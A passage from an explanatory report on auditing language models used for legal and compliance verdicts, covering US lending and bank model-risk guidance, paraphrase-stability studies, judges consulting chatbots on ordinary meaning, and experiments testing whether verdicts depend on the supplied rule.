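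The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, once applied this to algorithms, saying that lenders may not use complex ones if doing so leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons (ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders*, 2022). The agency added in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) that lenders may not rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms when those reasons don't specifically and accurately identify why they refused the applicant.

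On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the withdrawal is not necessarily final. The National Consumer Law Center points out that the CFPB did not question the documents' content in its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The center's online library marks the 2022 circular as withdrawn but not the CFPB's 2023 circular, which suggests that the 2023 circular was not withdrawn. A lender should confirm this against the official list.

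The withdrawal removed an interpretation but left the duty in place. The CFPB then amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the new rule removes the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful because of its unequal results. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special-purpose credit programs. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) lists the same three subjects, none of which concerns the reasons for a refusal.

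National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that the CFPB restated the duty for complex algorithms in a new circular on 5 May 2026. That would be surprising, because the agency explained its 2025 withdrawals by citing a policy against issuing guidance. Lenders should therefore look for the circular itself before citing it.

An auditor who checks such reasons has to watch for refusals with more than one ground. Under the invented benefits rule, a household with an income of 2,500 euros, savings of 14,000 euros and no disabled member fails on both income and savings. Lowering only the savings in a test would not change the verdict, even though the savings were a ground for refusal. The auditor has to bring the income within the limit first, then vary the savings.

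### Bank guidance that leaves language models out

American bank supervisors have long published guidance on model risk, the harm that can result when a bank relies on a model's output. On 17 April, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies, including the OCC, issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the main 2011 guidance and a 2021 statement on models that help banks comply with anti-money-laundering law. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

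The new guidance does not cover a bank's use of a language model to screen transactions or contracts. A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out tasks with some independence, because both are new and changing quickly. The guidance also excludes rule-based software that involves no statistical, economic or financial theory, so it covers neither kind of system that this audit compares. The guidance isn't binding, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it, although they can still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The OCC said in April that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

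Banks must still choose controls for the tools that the guidance leaves out, and the guidance's account of validation is a reasonable place to start. A validator assesses whether the model's design is sound, compares its output with actual outcomes and keeps monitoring it in use. People with enough expertise, independence and standing to force changes should challenge the results. These steps concern performance and documentation, and would not require a bank to show that a model's stated reasons are true.

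The second of those steps is hard to apply to legal verdicts. A bank can compare predicted defaults with actual ones, but no later event shows whether a contract breached a policy. Someone has to read both and decide, so the auditor of a compliance screen needs experts' verdicts for comparison, including on contracts that the screen cleared.

### What the auditor is allowed to see

An auditor who sees only answers can reword cases, change facts, delete or replace the supplied rule, and compare verdicts with those of experts. These methods can test many of the claims above, but only if the auditor can submit as many altered cases as needed, edit the whole prompt and keep the model version fixed. Someone with only a refusal letter can do none of this. Even a paying customer may be unable to keep the version fixed, as Simpson and colleagues found with Claude Opus 4.6.

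An auditor who can also read the model's reasoning can check whether the facts it cites affect the verdict. Some interfaces also let the auditor alter the reasoning partway through and see whether the verdict changes accordingly. If the provider shows only a summary of the reasoning, these tests apply only to the summary.

An auditor with access to a model's weights and activations can look for a representation of the disability exception inside the model, then alter the relevant activations and see whether the verdict changes. The auditor can also keep a copy of the model so that it stays the same between tests. An office that rents a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google doesn't get this access and can't keep a copy.

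Development records include the operator's prompts, past versions of the rule, test results and whatever the supplier discloses about training. An auditor can use them to learn whether anyone tested the disability exception before launch, or which income limit was in the prompt on the day of a refusal. They can't show how the model reached a verdict. Having the weights doesn't give an auditor these records, since anyone can download an open-weight model without learning what its developers trained it on.

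Suppliers often refuse access, citing confidentiality. Under Federal Reserve guidance, validating a vendor's product is still important even though the bank might not receive the vendor's code, data or methodology. European law offers a way around some refusals. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the CJEU held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the individual may see. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake.

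Data-protection authorities can also demand information from a "processor", a firm that handles personal data on another's behalf. A model supplier may be a processor, so a regulator could obtain evidence that an applicant, or an auditor working for the benefits office, could not.

### Verification, traceability and correction

None of the duties above says how easily an office must be able to repair a system after an audit finds a fault. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, include repair in a scheme of three capabilities. Neuro-symbolic systems combine a neural network, such as a language model, with explicit rules or logic. The scheme defines the capabilities as follows:

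- Verification means proving that a property holds for every possible input.
- Traceability means being able to reconstruct the exact chain of reasoning that led to a decision.
- Correction means changing the system's behaviour reliably without retraining the whole model.

The survey sorts systems into five families and rates each on verification, traceability and correction. In one family, a neural network turns the input into concepts, and explicit rules derive the result from them. A benefits system in which a language model reads the application and a program evaluates "I and (not S or D)" would belong to this family. Guo and colleagues rate this design high on traceability and correction but low on verification, because nobody can guarantee that the network reads every input correctly. They rate systems in which a solver makes the final decision high on verification and traceability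 but low on correction, because the network that guides the solver is hard to fix.

These ratings are the researchers' judgements about designs, not measurements, and some are poorly suited to legal work. The survey describes solver-based output as correct by definition, but it is correct only relative to the formula the solver receives. A solver given "(I and not S) or D" would evaluate it correctly and still approve households that the benefits rule excludes.

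In their survey, Guo and colleagues also give a high traceability rating to models that look facts up in a structured database, because auditors can see what the model retrieved. They acknowledge, though, that the model may ignore what it retrieved. A log of retrieved provisions therefore shows only what the model had available, and Sadhu and colleagues showed, by deleting rules, how little that can matter. Guo and colleagues also accept, more generally, that an auditor can't trust a log if the actual computation deviates from it.

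Guo and colleagues screened 191 papers for their survey and kept 150, requiring a focus on healthcare, finance or autonomous systems. Law was not one of those fields, though the survey touches on legal search tools. The journal *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* lists the survey as under review.

The survey is more useful on finance, where it cites two reviews, of 60 and 150 papers, that found almost no causal or counterfactual methods. Researchers mostly used SHAP, which assigns each input a share of the responsibility for an output. An applicant who learns that "savings" had a large share still doesn't know whether lower savings would have changed the verdict, which is what the CJEU suggested telling them.

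Correction is worth adding to an audit plan as a separate claim with its own test. A repair can cause new errors, as Simpson and colleagues' extra instruction did in the spacecraft cases, so an auditor should rerun old cases after every change. Traceability is better split into two claims, that the log is complete and that it matches what the system did. An auditor can verify the benefits formula in the survey's strict sense, but not a language model that reads free text. Testing can refute claims about such a model but never fully prove them.

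### Claims and the results that would refute them

Each claim below needs a named model version and a defined set of cases before anyone runs the test.

| Claim | Test | Access needed | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The research assistant cites real authorities that applied at the relevant date | Look up each authority in an official source | Answers | An invented authority, or a version of the law that did not apply |
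| Wording with no legal relevance does not affect the verdict | Run each case in several wordings, and repeat each wording | Answers | Verdicts differ more between wordings than between repeats of one wording |
| The verdict depends on the supplied rule | Delete, replace or negate the rule and keep the case the same | Answers, with control of the prompt | The verdict stays the same where the altered rule requires a different one |
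| The refusal letter names a factor that counted | Change that factor after removing any other ground for refusal | Answers with stated reasons | The model still refuses |
| The model uses the disability exception internally | Find activations that carry the disability and alter them | Activations and weights | The verdict does not respond, although the exception decides the case |
| The compliance screen catches breaches of the current policy | Compare its verdicts with experts' verdicts, including on contracts it cleared | Answers | It misses more breaches than the company set as its limit |
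| The translated code matches the legal text | Compare the two and run cases on which likely misreadings would differ | The code and the legal text | A case that the code and the law decide differently |
| Human reviewers catch wrong verdicts | Mix known errors into their normal work | The review process and its records | Reviewers approve most of the errors |
| A correction changes only what it should | Rerun old cases after the change | Answers and version records | A verdict changes in a case that the correction does not concern |
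| The log is complete enough to reconstruct a decision | Rebuild the prompt and settings for past cases from the log alone | Logs and development records | The log lacks the rule text, the model version or part of the prompt |

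## Testing whether the interpretation survives a change of wording

An auditor should first test how often rewording a case changes the model's verdict, because later tests need to be compared against that rate. If rewording alone changes the verdict in 40% of cases, a change in 45% of cases after deleting the rule is weak evidence that the rule mattered. Experiments like *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), which swaps one legal authority for another, need a paraphrase baseline for the same reason.

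### Running the test

The auditor fixes the facts and the legal question, and varies only how the prompt expresses them. For the invented household with 14,000 euros in savings and a disabled member, one version might mention the savings first and another the disability. A third might ask whether the household is ineligible instead of whether it is eligible. A fourth might offer the answers as options A and B, and a fifth might swap them. The auditor runs each version many times and counts how often the verdicts differ. Changing one thing at a time helps the auditor tell whether the wording or the order of options changed the verdict.

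Lawyers should agree that the versions mean the same thing before anyone runs the model. Changing "has a disabled member" to "lives with a disabled relative", for example, changes the case, because the second household may not have a disabled member in the legal sense. The lawyers shouldn't see the model's answers, because if they know that a verdict flipped, they will be tempted to find a difference in meaning that explains it.

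*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), though not a legal study, has a procedure for vetting paraphrases that is worth copying. The researchers discarded a paraphrase, rather than repairing it, if either of two graders rejected it on any criterion. They also read 50 paraphrases themselves and found no changes of meaning. They ran each accepted paraphrase four times, with the same settings as the original, and reported the change with a 95% confidence interval. Across 262 pairs of prompts, they detected no reliable shift in any of four models. They note that this result covers only the rewrites they tested.

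### Separating chance from wording

An auditor who runs each wording only once can't tell whether a difference in the answers comes from the wording or from chance. Suppose a model answers "eligible" in a share p of its runs on wording A and a share q of its runs on wording B. Two runs of A disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of B disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). A run of A and a run of B disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The table gives these probabilities for two invented models.

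| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Eligible" on wording A (p) | 70% | 90% |
| "Eligible" on wording B (q) | 70% | 40% |
| Disagreement between runs of the same wording, averaged over A and B | 0.42 | (0.18 + 0.48) / 2 = 0.33 |
| Disagreement between runs of different wordings | 0.42 | 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58 |
| Extra disagreement due to wording | 0 | 0.25 |

The last row always equals (p − q)². An auditor who ran each wording once on Model 1 would see conflicting verdicts 42% of the time and might blame the wording, even though it has no effect. Model 2's verdicts vary between runs of the same wording and also depend on the wording. The auditor should also report p and q, since an applicant can learn more from a drop from 90% to 40% than from the figure 0.25.

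An auditor has to estimate the true share of each verdict from a limited number of runs. If a model gives the minority verdict 5% of the time, three runs will all give the same verdict about 86% of the time, and 20 runs will do so about 36% of the time. A few identical answers are therefore poor evidence that a model is stable on a particular case.

### The same question, asked 20 times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, found that setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove chance from a model's answers, even though the software then always takes the most probable token. They took 500 US federal appeals court decisions with one dissenting judge and had OpenAI's o1 condense each into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. They then asked three models which party should win, repeating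 each question 20 times with identical text and a temperature of zero.

The researchers counted a question as unstable if even one of the 20 answers differed. By that measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. The measure is strict, and for GPT-4o and Gemini a disproportionate number of the unstable questions had only one or two answers that differed from the rest. They also tested o1, whose temperature users can't lower, on 50 of the questions and found it unstable on 14.

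Providers don't disclose enough to establish the cause, but one possible cause is rounding. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result, and a provider's servers may not always add in the same order. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then builds the rest of its analysis on that token.

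A legal expert reviewed pairs of answers in which a model had favoured opposite parties, and found no unsound analysis in any. The model had weighed the arguments differently. In one commercial speech case, the outcome depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the models sometimes found that it did and sometimes that it didn't.

These models are now old, and the questions were hard enough to divide the judges. The rates are therefore weak evidence about routine benefits cases, but they show that setting the temperature to zero does not remove the need for repeated runs.

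### The same question, asked nine ways

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' interpretations survive a change of wording in *Prompting from the bench*, first released as *Not ready for the bench*. They used 138 short insurance disputes that an earlier study had put to more than 1,300 Americans. In one, a minor accident damages the GPS in a driver's car. His policy covers car accessories, and the question is whether an ordinary speaker would call the GPS an "accessory".

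The researchers put each dispute to 15 models in nine ways. They asked whether the policy covered the customer, giving the choices as "yes or no" and as "no or yes". They also asked whether the policy did not cover the customer, whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that the customer was or wasn't covered, and which of two lettered options was right, with the options in both orders. They compared the probabilities of the possible answers directly, so random sampling can't explain the differences.

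In all but nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, at least one version of the question reversed the verdict. Some models barely responded to the facts. On the plain yes-or-no question, three gave the same answer to all 138 disputes.

That headline result slightly overstates how inconsistent the models are. One of the nine versions asks whether the model disagrees with a statement that the customer is not covered, which is confusing for people too, and no judge would put the question that way. GPT-4 answered all nine versions the same way on only five of the 138 disputes, but it gave the same answer to at least seven versions on 125 of them. Even so, after dropping the four versions that most often produced an answer different from the rest, only a third of the combinations were unanimous.

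GPT-4 also came closest to the human answers. Its probabilities on the yes-or-no question had an R² of 0.60 (1 would be a perfect fit) with the share of people who said the customer was covered. It predicted the majority's answer in 83% of disputes, using the cut-off that best fit the human answers, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". In one of its worst misses, a sculptor's bathtub cracked and leaked paint through the floor. The policy covered a sudden flow of water from "an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people said the damage was covered.

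Jonathan Choi, a legal scholar, tested the effect of wording on a larger scale in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*. He took five contract disputes, had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each, and found that various models' answers varied considerably with the wording. Purushothama and colleagues note that some of these paraphrases changed the wording substantially, so part of that variation may have occurred because the question itself had changed.

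### Newer models

Purushothama and colleagues mostly tested models with little training beyond next-word prediction and following instructions, because they wanted to check whether exposure to huge amounts of text is enough. Models that reason at length before answering may do better. In 2026, Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider ran a follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity*, with new human answers and fewer versions of the question. Purushothama and colleagues report that GPT-5 was relatively robust to rewording when it reasoned first, but that its answers still didn't track people's well.

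*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) also reports stable results. On 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% whether it received no extra instructions, an expert persona or a constrained answer format, so at most 2.8% of the questions can have moved between right and wrong from one prompt to another. But the researchers changed only the instructions, not the questions, and a test with one correct answer per question leaves out the disputes that reach a court.

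Other 2026 results are worse. *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) tested 19 models, including reasoning models, on constitutional arguments in 196,000 evaluations. The models labelled fewer than 70% of the arguments correctly, and logically irrelevant features of the arguments heavily influenced their answers. The open-weight reasoning models did worse than some mid-sized models without reasoning. The effect of worked examples on GPT-5.4, which Simpson and colleagues found in contract clauses, is also a failure of stability.

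Reasoning seems to reduce sensitivity to wording, then, but not reliably enough for an auditor to skip the test.

### Models as evidence of ordinary meaning

American judges often read a legal text as an ordinary speaker of English would. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, has argued that language models can help them do so. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), the parties disputed whether a landscaper's installation of an in-ground trampoline, with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap, was "landscaping" under his insurance policy. As Colorado Lawyer (2026) explains, the court didn't need to decide that question and ruled against him because he had said in his policy application that he didn't build playground equipment. Newsom agreed with the ruling and wrote separately to suggest that judges consider consulting models, as he had done with ChatGPT.

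Newsom mainly argues that models learn from a huge range of text, from novels to comment threads, so they can predict how ordinary people use a word. In a later case, *United States v. Deleon*, he asked what "physically restrained" means, since the defendant had threatened someone with a gun. According to The Decoder, he put the question to GPT, Claude and Gemini ten times, and the answers consistently described tangible force, by direct contact or with a device. The phrasing varied a little between runs, and Newsom thought this might even make models better predictors of everyday usage. He treats models as a supplement to dictionaries and other tools, and has since written that it would be "myopic to ignore them", as Policyholder Pulse's *AI and Insurance Policy Interpretation After Snell v. United Specialty* reports.

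Newsom repeated his questions without changing the wording, so he measured only how much the answers varied by chance. Purushothama and colleagues describe work by Waldon and colleagues, who took his two questions and got contrary answers by editing the prompts slightly. They were trying to make the models fail, so their result doesn't show how often a neutral rewording would change the answer. But a litigant would also have a reason to seek a different answer, and could keep rewording the question until a model gave one that suited the case.

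Newsom's point about variation is testable. If a model wavered because ordinary usage is divided, different models should waver on the same questions. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment they mostly didn't, with correlations between models of only 0.12 to 0.18. Those questions were about who should win, not what a word means, so the evidence is indirect. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) is more directly relevant. On 25 questions about what is reasonable, the models' answers tended to align with people's but were more uniform and leaned towards governments and corporations.

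Defenders of the method reply that judges and dictionaries are unreliable too. Eric Martínez found that GPT-4 matched the lay majority on 78% of questions from decided American cases, and concluded that models can track ordinary readers' understanding at least as well as courts do. It is fair to ask for that comparison, but Purushothama and colleagues, working from a similar figure, answer that a judge should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time and doesn't indicate when.

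Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, separate the objection that models give inconsistent answers from the objection that even a consistent answer may not measure what ordinary people understand. The second is harder to resolve, because courts have no known correct meaning to check an answer against. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, created a test with known answers by hiding a term in real contracts and asking people and models to predict it from the rest. Lay readers were right about half the time, practising lawyers 59% of the time and models 88% of the time. Where the parties had agreed an unusual term, the models' accuracy fell to about 60%, though they still beat every human group.

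This is the best evidence so far that models can extract meaning from a legal text, but it concerns what two parties would have written, not how the public understands "landscaping". On public understanding, a judge has more reason to trust a survey of ordinary readers. A model's answer deserves some weight only if the judge discloses the prompts and the answer stays the same across wordings that both parties accept.

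### Consistent errors and divided answers

A model's verdicts need to be stable, because if they depend on phrasing, identical applicants can get different results. Stability isn't enough, though, because a model can be wrong in the same way every time, as Claude Opus 4.6 was in all 70 runs of the spacecraft cases it had failed. Taking the majority verdict of many runs, a common remedy for instability, reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct an error like that.

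A stable answer can also hide a real disagreement. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers from a Thai bar exam. Where the grading rules were explicit, all of them agreed closely. Where the rules left open how heavily to penalise a missing citation, the examiners split two to one between two coherent readings, and 22 of the models matched or came close to the majority's reading. An agency that chose its model by how closely it agreed with the examiners would adopt that reading without anyone having decided it was right. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) makes a related point about Newsom's method, which assumes that a contested word has one correct meaning.

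The auditor should have several lawyers decide the test cases independently and mark those on which they disagree. Where the lawyers agree, it is a fault if the model's verdict changes with the wording. Where they disagree, a change may reflect real doubt about the law, but the applicant still shouldn't get a random result. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall a Virginia judge who settled a hard custody dispute by tossing a coin and was removed from the bench by the state's supreme court. A benefits office can send the disputed cases to an official, who chooses a reading and writes it into the rule supplied to the model, so that the next household with the same facts gets the same answer.

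## Testing whether the verdict depends on the rule

Adding a chosen interpretation to the rule given to the model helps the next household only if the model's verdict depends on the rule's text. An auditor can check this by changing the rule and keeping the case the same.

### Three ways to alter the rule

Suppose a model receives the full benefits rule and the details of the household with 14,000 euros in savings and a disabled member, and answers "eligible". The auditor keeps every word about the household, alters the rule and asks again. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, published in October 2026, Sadhu and colleagues used three alterations:

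- Deletion leaves the space for the rule empty.
- A swap puts in a rule from another domain, such as a duty to report data breaches. The researchers drew the other domain at random and used the rule text that occurred most often in it.
- Negation turns "must" and "shall" into "must not" and "shall not". It leaves "may", "can" and "should" alone, so a rule without "must" or "shall" has no negated version.

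The score is the share of verdicts that change. If 7 of 100 verdicts differ after deletion, the score is 0.07.

To judge whether a score is low, the auditor can work out what chance alone would produce. Let p be the share of "compliant" verdicts before the change and q the share after it. If the two verdicts on a case had nothing to do with each other, they would differ with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

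This is the same formula as for two wordings of one question. It gives 0.5 when half the verdicts are "compliant" both before and after. But one model in the study answered "compliant" 98.5% of the time with the original rules and 99.6% of the time with the altered ones:

```
0.985 × 0.004 + 0.996 × 0.015  =  0.0039 + 0.0149  =  0.019
```

A model that nearly always answers "compliant" can't change its verdict often, whatever the rule contains. Even if its few "non-compliant" verdicts before and after the rule change all fell on different cases, only 1.5% + 0.4% = 1.9% of verdicts would differ. Its score is therefore very weak evidence of how it treats rules.

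It is harder to say what a system that applies rules properly should score. A clerk who knows the statute by heart would decide most cases the same way without the text, so a low score for deletion shows only that the model didn't need it. The expected result of the swap is clearer. Nobody can breach a rule that doesn't apply to them, so every "non-compliant" verdict should arguably become "compliant", which would change about half the verdicts in a balanced set. Negation is the most direct test. If a company deletes data within 90 days, it complies with a rule that requires this but breaches the negated rule, and even a clerk who knows the original by heart should notice the change. But negating every "must" in a long rule can produce nonsense, and some verdicts should stay the same.

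The score counts changes whether or not the altered rule requires them. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe a low score as a reason to look more closely.

### The results for five models

Sadhu and colleagues tested five open-weight models, all released in 2024. Four are general-purpose, and the fifth, Llama-Guard-3-8B, is a guard model, trained to flag unsafe content in conversations. They took 200 cases from each of 20 domains, including the GDPR, American health-privacy law, EU rules on crypto-assets and GitHub's policies. One domain had only 146 cases, so each model judged 3,946. In most domains, half the cases were labelled "compliant". They prompted the general-purpose models to give a one-word verdict.

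| Model | Deletion | Swap | Negation | All alterations | Expected by chance | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.052 | 0.118 | 0.135 | 0.094 | 0.483 | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.064 | 0.079 | 0.060 | 0.070 | 0.500 | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.061 | 0.095 | 0.084 | 0.081 | 0.486 | 90.9% | 87.5% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.076 | 0.103 | 0.065 | 0.089 | 0.502 | 90.3% | 91.6% |
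| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 51.1% | 50.0% |

The general-purpose models kept more than 92% of their verdicts when the rule was deleted, and at least 86% when it was irrelevant or reversed. Two of them were slightly more accurate without the rule. Deleting the rule changed about 205 of Qwen's verdicts. Of these, 94 went from right to wrong, so roughly 110 must have gone from wrong to right.

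The guard model's results should be considered separately. Its developers trained it on 14 fixed safety categories, and the researchers put the legal rule where those categories normally go. The model then labeled almost everything compliant. The researchers present this as a warning against using such a model for a job it wasn't built for. It isn't evidence about how general-purpose models read rules.

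Scores varied somewhat between domains. The highest was 0.265, for Mistral on cybersecurity, but no other model showed the same effect in that domain. Across domains, the number of exceptions and cross-references in the rules had no detectable relation to the score. Rules with more deeply nested sentences had higher scores, though this finding is based on only 20 domains.

All five scores fell below the chance rate in a test that randomly re-paired the verdicts within each domain 10,000 times. This shows only that the same case tends to get the same verdict before and after the alteration, which would happen with any model whose verdicts depend on the case, whether or not they also depend on the rule. A better comparison would be a paraphrase baseline, the rate at which verdicts change when someone rewords the rule without altering its meaning.

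Sadhu and colleagues conclude that a compliance system's accuracy doesn't show that its verdicts depend on the supplied rule. The last two columns of the table are enough to establish this. The study's design leaves several other explanations open, so the results don't show that language models ignore rules.

### Cases that give away their own answer

One obvious explanation is that many of the cases can be judged without the rule. They come from a dataset that Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) built in *OmniCompliance-100K* with a search agent running on xAI's Grok-4.1. The agent received a rule, looked for eight to ten real incidents related to it, described each one and labelled it as complying with the rule or violating it. It was told to write neutral descriptions that wouldn't reveal the label, and it could use "closely analogous" incidents where no exact match existed. Three doctoral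 students in computational linguistics then rated how relevant the rule was in a sample of 2,220 cases, but not whether the label was correct.

Two of the examples printed in the paper show how this can go wrong. In one, the rule comes from an EU directive on money laundering and concerns how quickly national financial intelligence units, the public bodies that collect reports of suspicious transactions, should answer each other's requests. The case is about slow replies by the bank ING, and the label is "violates", though the rule puts no duty on banks. In the other, the rule is an introductory statement from SB 53, a Californian law signed in September 2025. The case is about the thin safety documentation that Mistral AI published with a model in late 2023, and the label is again "violates". A model could match both labels by noticing that the company did something that sounds bad, but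 not by applying the rule.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, August 2026), an earlier paper from the same group as *Verdict Without the Rule*, measured how well wording alone separates compliant cases from violating ones in this dataset. The study removed the field that describes each case's outcome and trained a simple classifier that only weighs which words occur. Its AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random compliant case above a random violating one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), was 0.90 with the rule included and 0.93 with the rule removed. A detector of positive and negative tone, fitted on film reviews, reached 0.91.

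The August audit examined seven public compliance benchmarks and judged that four of them, including one labelled by human experts, could largely be solved using word counts alone. Auditors should therefore check how well a public benchmark can be solved without the rules before they use it.

If the description of a case is enough to determine its label, a model isn't at fault for giving the same verdict after the rule is deleted. But this doesn't explain why so few verdicts changed when the rule was negated, which often makes the original label wrong.

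### Rules cut off at 300 characters

Part of the explanation may be that the standard prompt included only the first 300 characters of the rule. The money-laundering rule above breaks off just after the words "Shorter time limits", so the prompt omits that these apply in urgent cases and that a unit unable to answer in time should inform the unit that asked.

The cut could also have disabled the negation test in some cases. If a rule's only "must" comes after the first 300 characters, the altered prompt may be identical to the original. The negation sample was already small, since only 1,059 of the 3,946 cases had a rule containing "must" or "shall". Sadhu and colleagues list the cut as a limitation and leave its effect to future work.

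They did give the models the full text in one further experiment, which tried to make them pay attention to the rule. The new prompt told the model to copy out the clause that applied most directly and only then give its verdict. The researchers were mainly interested in the cases on which Llama-3.3-70B had kept its verdict under every alteration. No model became significantly more accurate on them, and Qwen's accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points. (Steering the models' activations brought no significant gain either.)

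This result is hard to interpret. The prompt changed both the instructions and the amount of rule text, so one effect could have masked the other. More importantly, the experiment measured accuracy, which was already about 92% on these cases for the two Llama models, while the original complaint was that verdicts didn't respond to the rule. Testing whether quoting the clause fixes that would require deleting or negating the rule again under the new prompt and counting how many verdicts change.

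### A subset chosen by its result

Sadhu and colleagues anticipated the objection that the rule isn't needed to judge most of their cases. For each model, they picked out the cases that it judged correctly with the rule and incorrectly without it. This subset had between 94 and 187 cases for each general-purpose model, and 49 for the guard model. Swapping the rule changed between 73% and 100% of verdicts on this subset, compared with at most 12% on the full set. They take this as a sign that models follow the rule closely when it decides the outcome.

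The choice of subset produces much of that effect. It contains only cases where deleting the rule had already reversed the verdict. A rule from an unrelated domain is about as much help as no rule, so swapping one in should usually reverse the verdict again. The high chance rate within the subset, between 0.67 and 1.00, shows this. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.73 against a chance rate of 0.72, and the guard model's perfect score equals its chance rate. Only Llama-3.1-8B clearly beat chance, with 0.78 against 0.67.

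Negating the rule gives better evidence because it keeps the rule's subject but changes what the rule requires. On the same subset, negation changed only 33% to 52% of the general-purpose models' verdicts, and none of these models exceeded its chance rate. With only 31 to 53 cases per model, these results are weak evidence, but they don't support the claim that the models follow the rule closely.

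Only six cases were in the subset for all four general-purpose models. If the law made the rule decisive in the cases in each model's subset, the models would probably agree more often on which cases those were. It seems at least as likely that many of the cases were borderline for a particular model, so almost any change to the prompt could have changed its verdict. Running the same cases with a reworded rule would distinguish between the two explanations.

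### Tax questions and contracts

Sadhu and colleagues also ran Llama-3.3-70B on two older collections of legal tasks, where its scores were three to four times higher. On 887 LegalBench questions about tax provisions and privacy policies, 25.5% of verdicts changed. Many of those changes may be one guess replacing another, because the model's accuracy there was 49.7%, no better than chance.

ContractNLI pairs contract excerpts with statements that the contract either supports or contradicts. On 387 of its cases, accuracy was 78.6%, and deleting the statement, which took the place of the rule, changed 31.8% of verdicts. A higher score is unsurprising here because deleting the statement removes the question itself. The two results do show that rule sensitivity depends on the material as well as the model, so an auditor can't apply a score from one kind of case to another, and a benefits office,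 for example, needs a score from benefits cases.

### Changing one decisive fact

An auditor can also keep the law fixed and change one fact that the verdict depends on. Under Article 234 of China's Criminal Law, intentionally causing a minor injury carries up to three years in prison, while causing a serious one carries three to ten. Changing only the grade of the injury in the case file from minor to serious should therefore raise the model's predicted sentence.

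Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, report a check of this type on 500 Chinese criminal cases. Collaborators with legal training edited a single decisive fact in each, such as the injury grade, the quantity of drugs or the amount of money. The researchers then counted how often the article, charge or sentence that the model gave moved in the direction the law requires. They compared three versions of the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

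| Version of the model | Charge prediction on ordinary cases (F1) | Moved as the law requires after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Before legal training | 0.573 | 43% |
| After fine-tuning on worked explanations | 0.871 | 61% |
| After further training with JPO | 0.928 | 83% |

JPO, the method the paper proposes, rewards a model for correct outcomes and for explanations whose steps fit together. The middle row matters most to an auditor because it shows a failure that the model's benchmark score did not reveal. That model predicted charges well on ordinary cases but failed to respond properly to the decisive fact in almost 40% of the edited cases.

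A larger model wrote the worked explanations used for training, and it had access to the court's actual judgment. When Kang and colleagues let it argue backwards from that judgment, the final model passed the fact test in 60% of cases instead of 83%.

This check counts any change in the sentence in the right direction as a success, so random changes would often pass. It includes no edits to irrelevant facts, so a model that changed its answer after any edit could do well. The model also received no legal text and had to rely on its training. A correct change therefore shows that the verdict depends on the fact, but not whether the model would follow a new version of Article 234 if given one. An audit of a system that receives its rule in the prompt has to vary the facts and the rule together.

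### Cases in which the rule must matter

The August audit tests whether the verdict depends on the rule by combining two rules with two cases, which gives four questions per test. In one test, the first rule allows a bank to run simplified checks on dormant accounts below a certain balance, with one limit for retail customers and another for institutions. The second rule swaps the two limits. Both cases concern a dormant account holding $2,500.

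| | Retail account with $2,500 | Institutional account with $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of $1,000 for retail and $5,000 for institutions | violation | compliant |
| Limits of $5,000 for retail and $1,000 for institutions | compliant | violation |

Each rule and each case appears once with each verdict, so the verdict can't be determined from the rule or the case alone. To get all four right, a model has to identify the type of account in the case, find the limit for that type and compare it with $2,500. A model that guesses gets all four right one time in 16.

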